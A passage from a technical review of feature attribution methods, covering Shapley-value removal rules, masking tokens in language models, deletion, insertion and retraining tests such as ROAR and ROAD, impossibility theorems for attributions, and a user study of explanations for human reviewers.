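Learning to handle missing features therefore made the agent lose far more often. Against an opponent that used 1,000 simulations, the agent trained with up to half the colours hidden lost about a third of its games, while the agent that always saw the colours lost very few. Wäldchen and colleagues still describe the first agent as capable and say they could not beat it themselves. In one game between two perfect players, it picked 39 of the 41 best moves, as many as the agent with full information. The agent trained with up to all colours hidden picked 29.

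Practice with hidden colours helped when the researchers hid colours during play. The agent without this practice fell towards the level of random moves. The half-hidden agent also got worse as more colours were hidden, but it stayed better than random even with none visible.

For attribution, $v(S)$ was the probability that an agent, seeing only the colours in $S$, gave to the move it preferred on the full board. The researchers estimated Shapley values from about 26,500 random orders of the colours, enough by their calculation to keep the error within 0.01 with 99% probability. The calculation assumes that each change in the agent's probability lies in a range of width 1, but the change can be anything from −1 to 1. The limit guaranteed with 99% probability is therefore 0.02, which is still small.

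The half-hidden agent had never seen a board with most of its colours missing, so the researchers counted a piece's contribution only in orders where at least half the colours were already visible. These partial Shapley values satisfy symmetry and the dummy property but not efficiency, so they do not add up to the difference between the agent's output for the full board and its output with all colours hidden.

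To test the scores, the researchers took 500 final positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The right answer was the three pieces that the move completed into a line of four. In at least 75% of the positions, the three highest-scoring pieces included at least two of these. Using all the orders gave worse results than stopping at half, even for the agent that had trained with up to all colours hidden. On many boards, that agent's moves became essentially random once more than half the colours were missing.

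Wäldchen and colleagues blame the training objective. The agents learned to win, and with few colours visible there may be no clearly best move, so training does little to determine the probabilities. A classifier has a definite target even when few features are visible, because the probability of a class given partial evidence is well defined.

A perfect player would not follow the conditional rule either. Suppose the visible colours fit two boards, one with a 51% probability where the left column wins and one with a 49% probability where the right column wins. Averaging the player's moves on the full boards gives 51% left and 49% right. But the player wins most often by always choosing left, so $v(S)$ for that move is 1. The researchers suggest training agents to estimate their chance of winning instead, or giving classifiers an "I don't know" option that scores better than a wrong answer.

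### A tournament between attribution methods

The second half of the study compared attribution methods in head-to-head games played by the half-hidden agent. At each turn, a method explained the move the agent would make on the full board. The program then showed the agent only the half of the colours with the highest scores, and the agent used those to choose its actual move. Every pair of methods was compared over 1,000 games.

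Three methods did best, with similar results: DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks), guided backpropagation (a modified form of the gradient), and a search for a small set of colours that preserves the agent's preference for its move. Plain gradients and two methods that pass relevance backwards through the network did worse, and SmoothGrad came last. The search optimises almost exactly what the tournament rewards, so it is impressive that two general-purpose methods did about as well.

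The sampled Shapley values did not take part. On the test with lines of four, they did much worse than DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation, plain gradients and one of the relevance methods. A sound definition of $v$ therefore did not guarantee a better ranking, at least with agents that behaved unreliably on sparse boards.

The agent learned from random masks before any method chose a mask, so it could not have learned the kind of code Jethani and colleagues describe. But the tournament measures how useful the revealed information is, which is not quite the same as whether the explanation is correct. For example, a method that reveals an opponent's threat will win games even if the agent chose its original move for some other reason.

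### From game pieces to pixels

Wäldchen and colleagues chose a board game partly because its pieces are less predictable from their neighbours than pixels are. A random arrangement of pieces can be a valid position if both players have the right number, while random pixels almost never form a photograph. They note that hiding random pixels would not work for images, because a network could often infer the picture from the rest.

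Suppose that the evidence for a class lies in 100 neighbouring pixels, any one of which is enough to reveal it. If training hides each pixel independently with probability one half, all 100 are hidden together about once in $10^{30}$ images, which is effectively never. If the share of hidden pixels is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each image, all 100 are hidden in about one image in 101. Even then, the Shapley value credits only the first of the 100 pixels to appear in each ordering, so each pixel receives a hundredth of the total when averaged over all orderings.

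Hiding whole patches removes the evidence more often than hiding single pixels, which is one reason image methods use patches or superpixels as features. Neighbouring patches still partly predict one another, and a network trained to handle missing features will use the visible patches to infer what is hidden.

Connect Four has a small version of the same problem. The players alternate, so the number of pieces on the board determines how many belong to each. If the colour of only one piece is hidden, a player can work it out by counting. For a perfect player, hiding the colour of any single piece would therefore change nothing, and occlusion would give every piece a score of zero.

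Hiding a piece's colour in the game also removes less information than masking part of an image. The agent still receives the piece's position, which helps it choose a move even without the colour, whereas a masked patch of a photograph gives a classifier no such partial information about its content. The win rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy an image classifier would lose by training on partly masked images.

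### Leaving a token out of a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, each position gathers information from other positions through attention, a weighted average in which the model sets the weights. This gives a program several ways to withhold a token:

| Method | Length and positions | What the rest of the text can read at the gap |
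|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | The text gets shorter and later tokens move forward | Nothing, but the neighbours are now adjacent |
| Insert a placeholder | No change | The placeholder |
| Block attention to the token | No change | Nothing |
| Average over possible tokens | No change | Ordinary tokens, weighted by probability |

Deleting a word often leaves an ordinary sentence, which is an advantage for a model trained only on ordinary text, but the sentence may have a new meaning. "He is a green hand" describes a beginner, and "He is a hand" does not describe anyone. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids deletion because deletion changes the tokens' positions and requires retokenising the text. Instead, it blocks attention to the withheld token from every position in the text.

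Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also block attention, in every layer of the model. If the model processed "He is a green hand" normally and they blocked "green" only while it wrote its answer, its internal state for "hand" would already include the idea of a beginner, so most of the meaning of "green" would remain.

Blocking a token also strengthens the others. Attention weights add up to 1, so if the blocked token had the weight $a_j$, every other weight $a_i$ becomes

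$$\frac{a_i}{1 - a_j}.$$

If three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the program blocks the first, the others rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The output changes both because one token is missing and because the model now relies more on the rest. The effect can be large for the first token of a text, which gets a lot of attention in many language models whatever it is. The model predicts the next word from the position of the prompt's last token, so that token still affects the prediction even if every other position is blocked from attending to it.

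Measuring the effects of removal requires running the model once for each altered text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by learning to predict the effects from attention weights. In each of 2,000 examples, they blocked a random half of the text 32 times, and they then fitted one coefficient for each attention head (each of the separate attention calculations within a layer). This takes about 64,000 runs, but attributing a new text afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run. The predictions were about as good as those from a linear model fitted separately for each text using many removals.

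Their predictor estimates what the original language model would do if the program blocked part of the text, so it also reproduces any distortion that blocking causes. They call it a surrogate model, but it is not one in the sense used here, because it cannot process a text with gaps.

### Using the language model's own probabilities

A classifier has no defined output for a partial input, but in a sense a language model does. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a complete text gives the probability of that text. The laws of probability then determine how likely a response is when one token of the prompt is unknown.

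Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this to define the score of a prompt token as

$$A = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_w P(r \mid p_w)\,B(w)},$$

where $r$ is the response, $p$ is the prompt, and $p_w$ is the prompt with the token $w$ in the gap. $B(w)$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the probability of $w$ after the words before the gap, multiplied by the probability of the words after the gap once $w$ is in place.

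Suppose "green" and "good" are the only candidates in "He is a … hand". After "He is a", the model gives "good" a probability of 0.05 and "green" 0.001. The probability that "hand" comes next is 0.001 after "good" and 0.05 after "green". Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.00005 for each candidate, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If the response "beginner" has a probability of 0.6 when the sentence contains "green" and 0.02 when it contains "good", the weighted average is 0.31 and the score for "green" is $\ln(0.6/0.31)$, or about 0.66.

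This is the conditional rule with the language model as its own generator. Every input consists of ordinary tokens, and there is no second model to introduce errors. But a token that the context makes obvious gets little credit, just as it does when BERT fills the gap. The sum also runs over the entire vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one gap takes 100,000 terms and two gaps take ten billion, so exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute. Chat models may also be poorly suited to this method, since their final training often rewards only good responses and does not require realistic probabilities for what users write.

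### Whether a mask token is neutral

Using a placeholder takes much less compute, because each subset of features needs only one run of the model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* to compare how 50 open language models react to small changes in a question's format. They replace withheld words with a mask token, and write that this removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

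That claim has some basis for BERT, which was trained to predict words replaced by a mask token, but only when masking is light. BERT's original training replaced about 12% of the tokens with the mask, whereas attribution methods often hide half the text or more. A classifier built on BERT may also have been fine-tuned without any masks.

The models in the study are not like BERT. They learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, and most have no mask token, so Qin and colleagues had to substitute others:

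- For Llama 2 and Mistral, they used the token for unknown text. Llama 2 breaks unfamiliar characters into bytes, so it would hardly ever have met this token in training.
- For Llama 3, they used a token that its developers had set aside for future use.
- For most Qwen models, they used the token that marks the end of a document.
- For two sizes of Qwen3, they used a token meant for padding images.

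None of these tokens means "a word is missing here". The end-of-document token marks the end of a text, so if it appears in the middle of a question, a model could process the next words as the start of a new text. A token that never appeared in training has no learned meaning, but it still affects the network's computation. Programs normally add padding tokens to make texts equally long and block attention to them, so training does not prepare a model for padding that it can attend to.

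Qin and colleagues also rely on a theorem that interactions add up to the model's output for every masked version of the text. The interaction between "green" and "hand", for example, is the value with both words visible, minus the values with only one of them, plus the value with neither. The theorem follows from algebra and holds for any $v$, even one based on a misleading placeholder, so it is not evidence that the placeholder is neutral.

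The choice of token could also affect their comparisons between models. They report that larger models are less sensitive to formatting. In the Qwen3 series, the scores for the 4-billion, 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models are 1.484, 1.499 and 1.425, where lower means less sensitive. The small rise between the 4-billion and 8-billion models goes against the trend, and it coincides with a change of mask from the end-of-document token to the image-padding token. The rise may have another cause, but because the mask and the model size change together, we can't tell from these scores.

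Placeholders can also shift credit between whole types of input. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, study models that answer questions about pictures. They replace all the image tokens, all the text tokens or both with the padding token, and record how far the log-probability of the model's response falls. If these falls are $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, the image's Shapley value is

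$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\bigr),$$

and the text's follows by swapping $I$ and $T$. Yuan and colleagues then rescale the scores of individual image tokens to match the image's share.

Suppose the falls are 6 for the image, 10 for the text and 12 for both. The image gets 4, the text gets 8, and the image's share is 33%. Suppose also that replacing the question with a long run of padding tokens disrupts the model's output and adds 2 to both $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$. The image still gets 4, but the padding raises the text's credit to 10, so the image's share drops to 29%.

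Researchers can test a placeholder the way Jain and colleagues tested mask colours. If two placeholders both remove a word and add nothing, they should produce nearly the same attributions, and so should blocking attention. Large differences would mean that at least one of the methods adds something. Similar attributions would be weaker evidence, since all the methods could disturb the model in similar ways.

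Fine-tuning the language model on texts with the placeholder in random positions would give the placeholder the meaning that Qin and colleagues intend. But the attributions would then describe the fine-tuned model, which may respond to complete prompts differently from the original.

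## Testing attributions by removing features

The correct attribution scores for a real classifier aren't known, so researchers test attributions indirectly, most often by removing features in the order of their scores and recording how the classifier's output changes. The test also has to replace the removed features with something, so it needs its own removal rule.

### Deletion and insertion tests

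A deletion test takes four steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature and run the classifier.
3. Replace the next feature as well, run the classifier again, and continue until no original values are left.
4. Plot the outputs against the number of replaced features, and measure the area under the curve.

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) calls this procedure pixel-flipping and treats a smaller area as better, because the output should fall quickly when the most relevant features are removed first. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the real values from the highest score to the lowest, so a larger area is better.

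If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features, the two areas are

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} v(D \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} v(T_k).$$

The $v$ in these formulas depends on the test's removal rule, which may differ from the rule used to compute the attributions. Occlusion scores feature $i$ by $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$, so if the two rules are the same, its top-ranked feature is by definition the one whose removal lowers the output most. No other method can then beat occlusion on the first step of that deletion test. This is not guaranteed if the test uses a different rule. Pham and colleagues found the same circularity in text, where each test was biased towards the attribution method that removed words the same way.

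A steep fall in the network's output can also mislead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, ran the deletion test on two image networks and filled the gaps by simple inpainting. With integrated gradients, the output fell fastest at first but then stopped falling. The review links this to adversarial examples, small changes that disrupt a network's output but leave the picture recognisable. A method can therefore do well early in the test by finding pixels that confuse the network, even if most of the evidence for the class is still visible.

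### How the replacement picks the winner

Picard and colleagues demonstrate the circularity with a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. Replacing feature $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so removing features in descending order of $w_i x_i$ gives the smallest deletion area. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives this order, as do integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE if they also use a baseline of zero. The plain gradient, $w_i$, usually gives a different order.

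The researchers then change the test so that it removes a feature by adding uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to its value, instead of setting the value to zero. On average this changes the output by $w_i/2$, whatever the value of $x_i$, so the best order for removing features depends only on the weights. They conclude that the plain gradient is now optimal, as is SmoothGrad, which gives the same scores for a linear model.

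Their proof has the order backwards. Adding noise with a positive average raises the output when the weight is positive, so the area is smallest when the features with the lowest weights come first. The plain gradient would be optimal if the test subtracted the noise.

For example, take $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 6), where the output is 9. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks the first feature higher. The gradient times the input is (3, 6), which ranks the second feature higher. These are the average outputs after one and two replacements, with their sums:

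| Removal rule in the test | First feature replaced first | Second feature replaced first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 6 + 0 = 6 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Gradient times input |
| Subtract noise | 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 | 8.5 + 7 = 15.5 | Plain gradient |
| Add noise | 10.5 + 11 = 21.5 | 9.5 + 11 = 20.5 | Reverse of the plain gradient |

The error does not affect the main conclusion, that the test's removal rule can determine which method scores better. Both methods describe this model correctly. The gradient gives the model's response to a small change in each feature, and the gradient times the input gives each feature's contribution compared with zero. A deletion test favours the method that measures the same change the test makes when it replaces a feature.

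### Tests on real images

The ablation tests in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* show a similar pattern. They compared baselines for integrated gradients on 1,000 photographs that an ImageNet network had classified correctly, replacing the top-ranked pixels with either the mean or a blurred copy. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did about as well as these two when the test also removed pixels by blurring.

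Single pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, so another test in the article removed a whole box centred on each map's centre of mass. All the baselines did about equally well in this test, and only slightly better than random scores. Objects in photographs tend to be near the middle, and so is the centre of mass of a random map.

Attributions need to be tested because a map can look sensible and still miss what the network uses. The article describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits in which the shade of grey in the top left corner encoded the correct answer. An edge detector's map looked more sensible because it outlined the digit, but expected gradients highlighted the corner, which the network relied on.

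Picard and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with over 15 attribution methods, the network ResNet50 and more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used 11 baselines in the tests:

- single colours: zero, the dataset's mean, the median or a random colour
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- the mean colour of the photograph itself
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
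- scrambled frequencies, which change either the strength or the position of the image's wave patterns

The ranking of the methods under deletion changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a baseline that suited it. The ranking under insertion was much more stable. On a vision transformer, the deletion ranking was as unstable as on ResNet50, and the insertion ranking was somewhat less stable.

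The stability of insertion does not make it trustworthy. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by comparing its internal features in the network with those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones. They suggest that insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly turn an unfamiliar image into a familiar one, whichever baseline the test starts from.

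These percentages favour deletion less than they appear to. Any falling deletion curve has most of its area near the start, where the image is almost intact. Two methods can have the same outputs there and differ only later, so the part of the curve that contributes most of the score may not determine the ranking.

### Subtracting one test from the other

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) propose a score called symmetric relevance gain to make rankings depend less on the test's removal rule. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, as in DiffID. With it, they report consistent rankings across 40 removal strategies.

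But when Picard and colleagues computed the combined score for 12 attribution methods with 10 baselines, the rankings still changed with the baseline, about as much as for the separate tests. They suspect that the original study lacked baselines that remove a lot of information.

The linear model shows that subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area cannot solve the problem in general. For a given removal rule, the order that minimises the deletion area also maximises the insertion area, and therefore the difference. The best-scoring order is still that of $w_i x_i$ if the test sets features to zero, and that of $w_i$ if it subtracts noise. Combining the deletion and insertion tests may reduce random variation in the rankings, but tests with different removal rules still measure different things.

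### Removing information without creating strange images

In these tests, whatever replaces the removed features should eliminate their evidence and still leave an image the network can process normally. Picard and colleagues measured the loss of evidence by the fall in the network's logits, and found that the ordinary baselines that removed more information also made the images less familiar to the network. Some baselines also contained false evidence, since ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to an image made entirely of filler.

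Inpainting produces more natural images but can restore the evidence that was removed, as with the snow behind the animal. In another of their examples, one map selected random pixels and another a coherent region, but the inpainter rebuilt the same content in both cases, so the maps got the same deletion score. The Stable Diffusion metric described earlier avoids restoring the original class by prompting for a rival class, but that changes what the test measures.

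Their own baseline is the synthetic image described earlier. To construct it, they keep the average strength of each frequency in the dataset, written $r$, and adjust only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns fall. The search looks for

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \bigl\|f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image and $f_\ell$ gives the features that enter the network's last layer. If all these features are zero, only the last layer's constant terms affect the output.

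This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the ordinary ones. Some of that success follows from the design, because the search pushes towards zero the same features that are used to measure removed information. Even if the whole baseline image is neutral, pasting patches of it into a photograph creates new edges and outlines, which can cause missingness bias. A better trade-off also does not prove that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more accurate.

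### Retraining on the altered images

Another approach is to make the altered images familiar by training on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image, such as 30%, with the mean colour.
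3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy is better, because it suggests that the removed pixels contained useful information.

Removing pixels at random shows how much retraining matters. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on such images still reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's loss of accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the altered images rather than from missing information.

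On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad did not help. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Squaring the scores of the three basic methods, without averaging, made them slightly better than random, so part of their poor result may come from ranking pixels with strong negative scores last.

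A harder problem for ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one that the attributions explain. In the two-feature data, suppose again that the true label equals the second feature, while the classifier is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and is right in 80% of cases. A correct attribution credits the first feature, and a model retrained without it is 100% accurate because it still has the second. An incorrect attribution credits the second feature, and a model retrained without it is 80% accurate. ROAR ranks the incorrect attribution higher because removing the feature it credits leaves the retrained model less accurate.

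The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues use to defend retraining has a similar problem. Four of its 16 features carry a signal about the label, and all 16 share some noise. They consider the worst possible ranking to be one that puts the other 12 features first. Without retraining, removing those 12 features quickly lowers accuracy, and they treat this as a failure of the ordinary test. But a linear model can use the 12 features to cancel the shared noise in the other four. For example, if $x_1$ is signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the same noise, the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal. The original model depends on such features, and the fall in accuracy partly reflects this. ROAR measures whether a new model could predict accurately without them.

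In 2021, Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed training models on masked inputs from the start, so that researchers could test the same model they explain. They argued, in Picard and colleagues' summary, that a network's output on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random initial weights, which users do not expect an explanation to reflect. The Connect Four tournament tested attribution methods on an agent trained this way. Researchers cannot use this approach to evaluate explanations of an existing classifier that must stay unchanged.

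### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map marks the object, so ROAR covers it. The retrained network can then infer the side from the position of the covered area, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores badly.

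In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, networks that were given only the masks, with no pixel values, identified the class with up to almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. A fixed filler colour makes the mask easy to detect, so the mask can reveal the class in any test that retrains a network on images filled this way.

To hide the mask's outline, they estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal neighbours 1/12, so the weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal neighbours 0.3, the estimate is $4 \times 0.6/6 + 4 \times 0.3/12 = 0.5$. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. They then add a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the estimates by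 their smoothness.

Rong and colleagues compared the rankings of eight attribution methods across different versions of the test. A rank correlation of 1 means that two versions agree completely, and 0 means that they do not agree at all:

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first or least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
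| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference, they dropped it and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with about 65 minutes with ROAR.

The higher agreement is an improvement, but two tests can agree and both be wrong. The eight methods were also variants of only two, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. In smooth areas, estimating removed pixels from their neighbours restores much of the content. A map that correctly marks a plain blue sky could get a poor score, because the test would replace the sky with more blue.

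### Blurred maps get better scores

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tests ROAR and ROAD by changing attribution maps without using the model. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet Gaussian blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. The comparisons covered three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, and some of the differences were small.

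The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On photographs of 200 bird species, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy with a random 50% of the pixels removed, but 28% with one random rectangle of the same area removed. Neither mask depends on the network. Removing scattered pixels leaves enough neighbours to infer what is missing, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird. Among the attribution methods, smoother masks were also associated with lower accuracy. This may help explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

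The blurring experiment alone would be weaker evidence, because blurring can make a noisy ranking more accurate even though it adds no information, just as averaging several poor measurements can give a better estimate. Some of the improvement in score could therefore reflect a more accurate ranking. This objection doesn't apply to the random rectangles, which contain no information about the network. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps beside their scores.

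### What a score lets a reader infer

A method could pass all these tests and still not answer the question that a reader brings to it. A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Both questions concern how the output changes near the actual input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many attribution methods cannot reliably answer them. The theorem has four conditions:

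- The scores satisfy completeness, measured from the average output over the baseline distribution.
- The method is linear in the following sense. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The baseline distribution gives the feature some probability of lying outside the range that the question concerns, though still within its possible values.
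- The possible models include ones that combine the local behaviour in question with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Suppose a reader uses only a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Let the sensitivity and specificity be the chances of a correct decision under each description, for the least favourable model that fits it. The theorem states that

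$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in this worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

A single feature is enough to see why. Take the input $x = 1$ and the baseline 0, and compare these models:

| Model | From 0 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Near the input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | $x$ | Rises | 1 |
| B | $3x$ | $2 - x$ | Falls | 1 |
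| C | $5 - 9x$ | $x$ | Rises | −4 |

Completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Models A and B have the same score, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Models A and C behave identically near the input but have very different scores. One can produce any score with any local behaviour by changing the model only between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input.

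The theorem covers integrated gradients, expected gradients, Baseline Shapley and SHAP with the marginal rule. SHAP with the conditional rule can violate the linearity condition when features are correlated. In the two-feature example, it does so by giving 0.15 to the unused feature. This does not make it a safer guide, because changing that feature would not change the output.

Choosing a different baseline doesn't avoid the result as long as the baseline can lie outside the range in question. Using the dataset's mean instead of zero changes the comparison, but the score still depends on how the model behaves far from the input. If the question is whether an extra $1,000 of income would help an applicant, the useful baseline is the same applicant with $1,000 more income. The attribution is then the difference between the model's outputs for the two cases.

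A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead for ordinary trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would help more than lowering it and at identifying features that strongly affect the output. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

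The theorem leaves the scores valid as defined, since they still divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. But it is a mistake to read a positive score as a reason to raise the feature, or a score of zero as proof that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect. To find out how changing a feature affects the prediction, they recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which measures the effect directly.

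### Explanations in the hands of reviewers

People may also use attributions less literally, as one aid among others when reviewing a case. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the April 2026 comparison of eight Shapley definitions, tested how this use affects decisions. Its five datasets covered maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. Only five of its 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and usually the four features with the largest attributions, then decided whether the case was risky. The layout stayed the same, and only the Shapley definition behind the attributions changed.

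Two of the eight definitions draw their replacements from counterfactual cases. One searches for altered versions of the case that reach a target output, and the other uses real cases whose outputs fall within a chosen range. In the table below, lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The comparison is with cases shown without an explanation for accuracy and confidence, and with the average explanation for clarity:

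| Removal rule | Deletion | Insertion | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Product of marginals | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
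| Altered versions of the case | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Cases within an output range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the output-range rule had the best insertion score, yet participants found the explanations from these two the least clear. The deletion scores varied so much between datasets and models that most of the differences are not meaningful. If the test removed features by setting them to zero, it would also favour the zero baseline, for the same reason as in the linear model.

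The study concludes that the usual metrics poorly predict how useful people find an explanation, which is a good reason not to use deletion scores to choose explanations for human reviewers. This result is not evidence that the metrics fail at their own purpose, because an accurate account of a complicated model can be hard to read. The study still recommends them for debugging.

The study found no reliable gain in accuracy, but its estimates are imprecise. The odds ratio for the conditional rule was 0.99, and the data are compatible with values from about 0.7 to 1.4, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

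Confidence rose most clearly with the conditional rule, the mean baseline and the altered versions of the case. With the conditional rule, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 58% greater than without an explanation. The uniform and marginal rules had little or no clear effect, so the paper's claim that explanations "consistently" raised confidence is too strong.

The comparison between rules also has a weakness. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained a network for each rule to estimate its Shapley values, much as FastSHAP does. These networks picked the correct top feature 90% of the time for the zero baseline, 63% for the conditional rule and 53% for the altered versions of the case. The last two were among the three rules whose explanations raised confidence most, but those explanations were often wrong about which feature mattered most by the rule's own definition.

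The paper warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but people can feel more confident in a decision without changing it. A direct test would measure whether reviewers accept the model's wrong predictions more often when shown an explanation.
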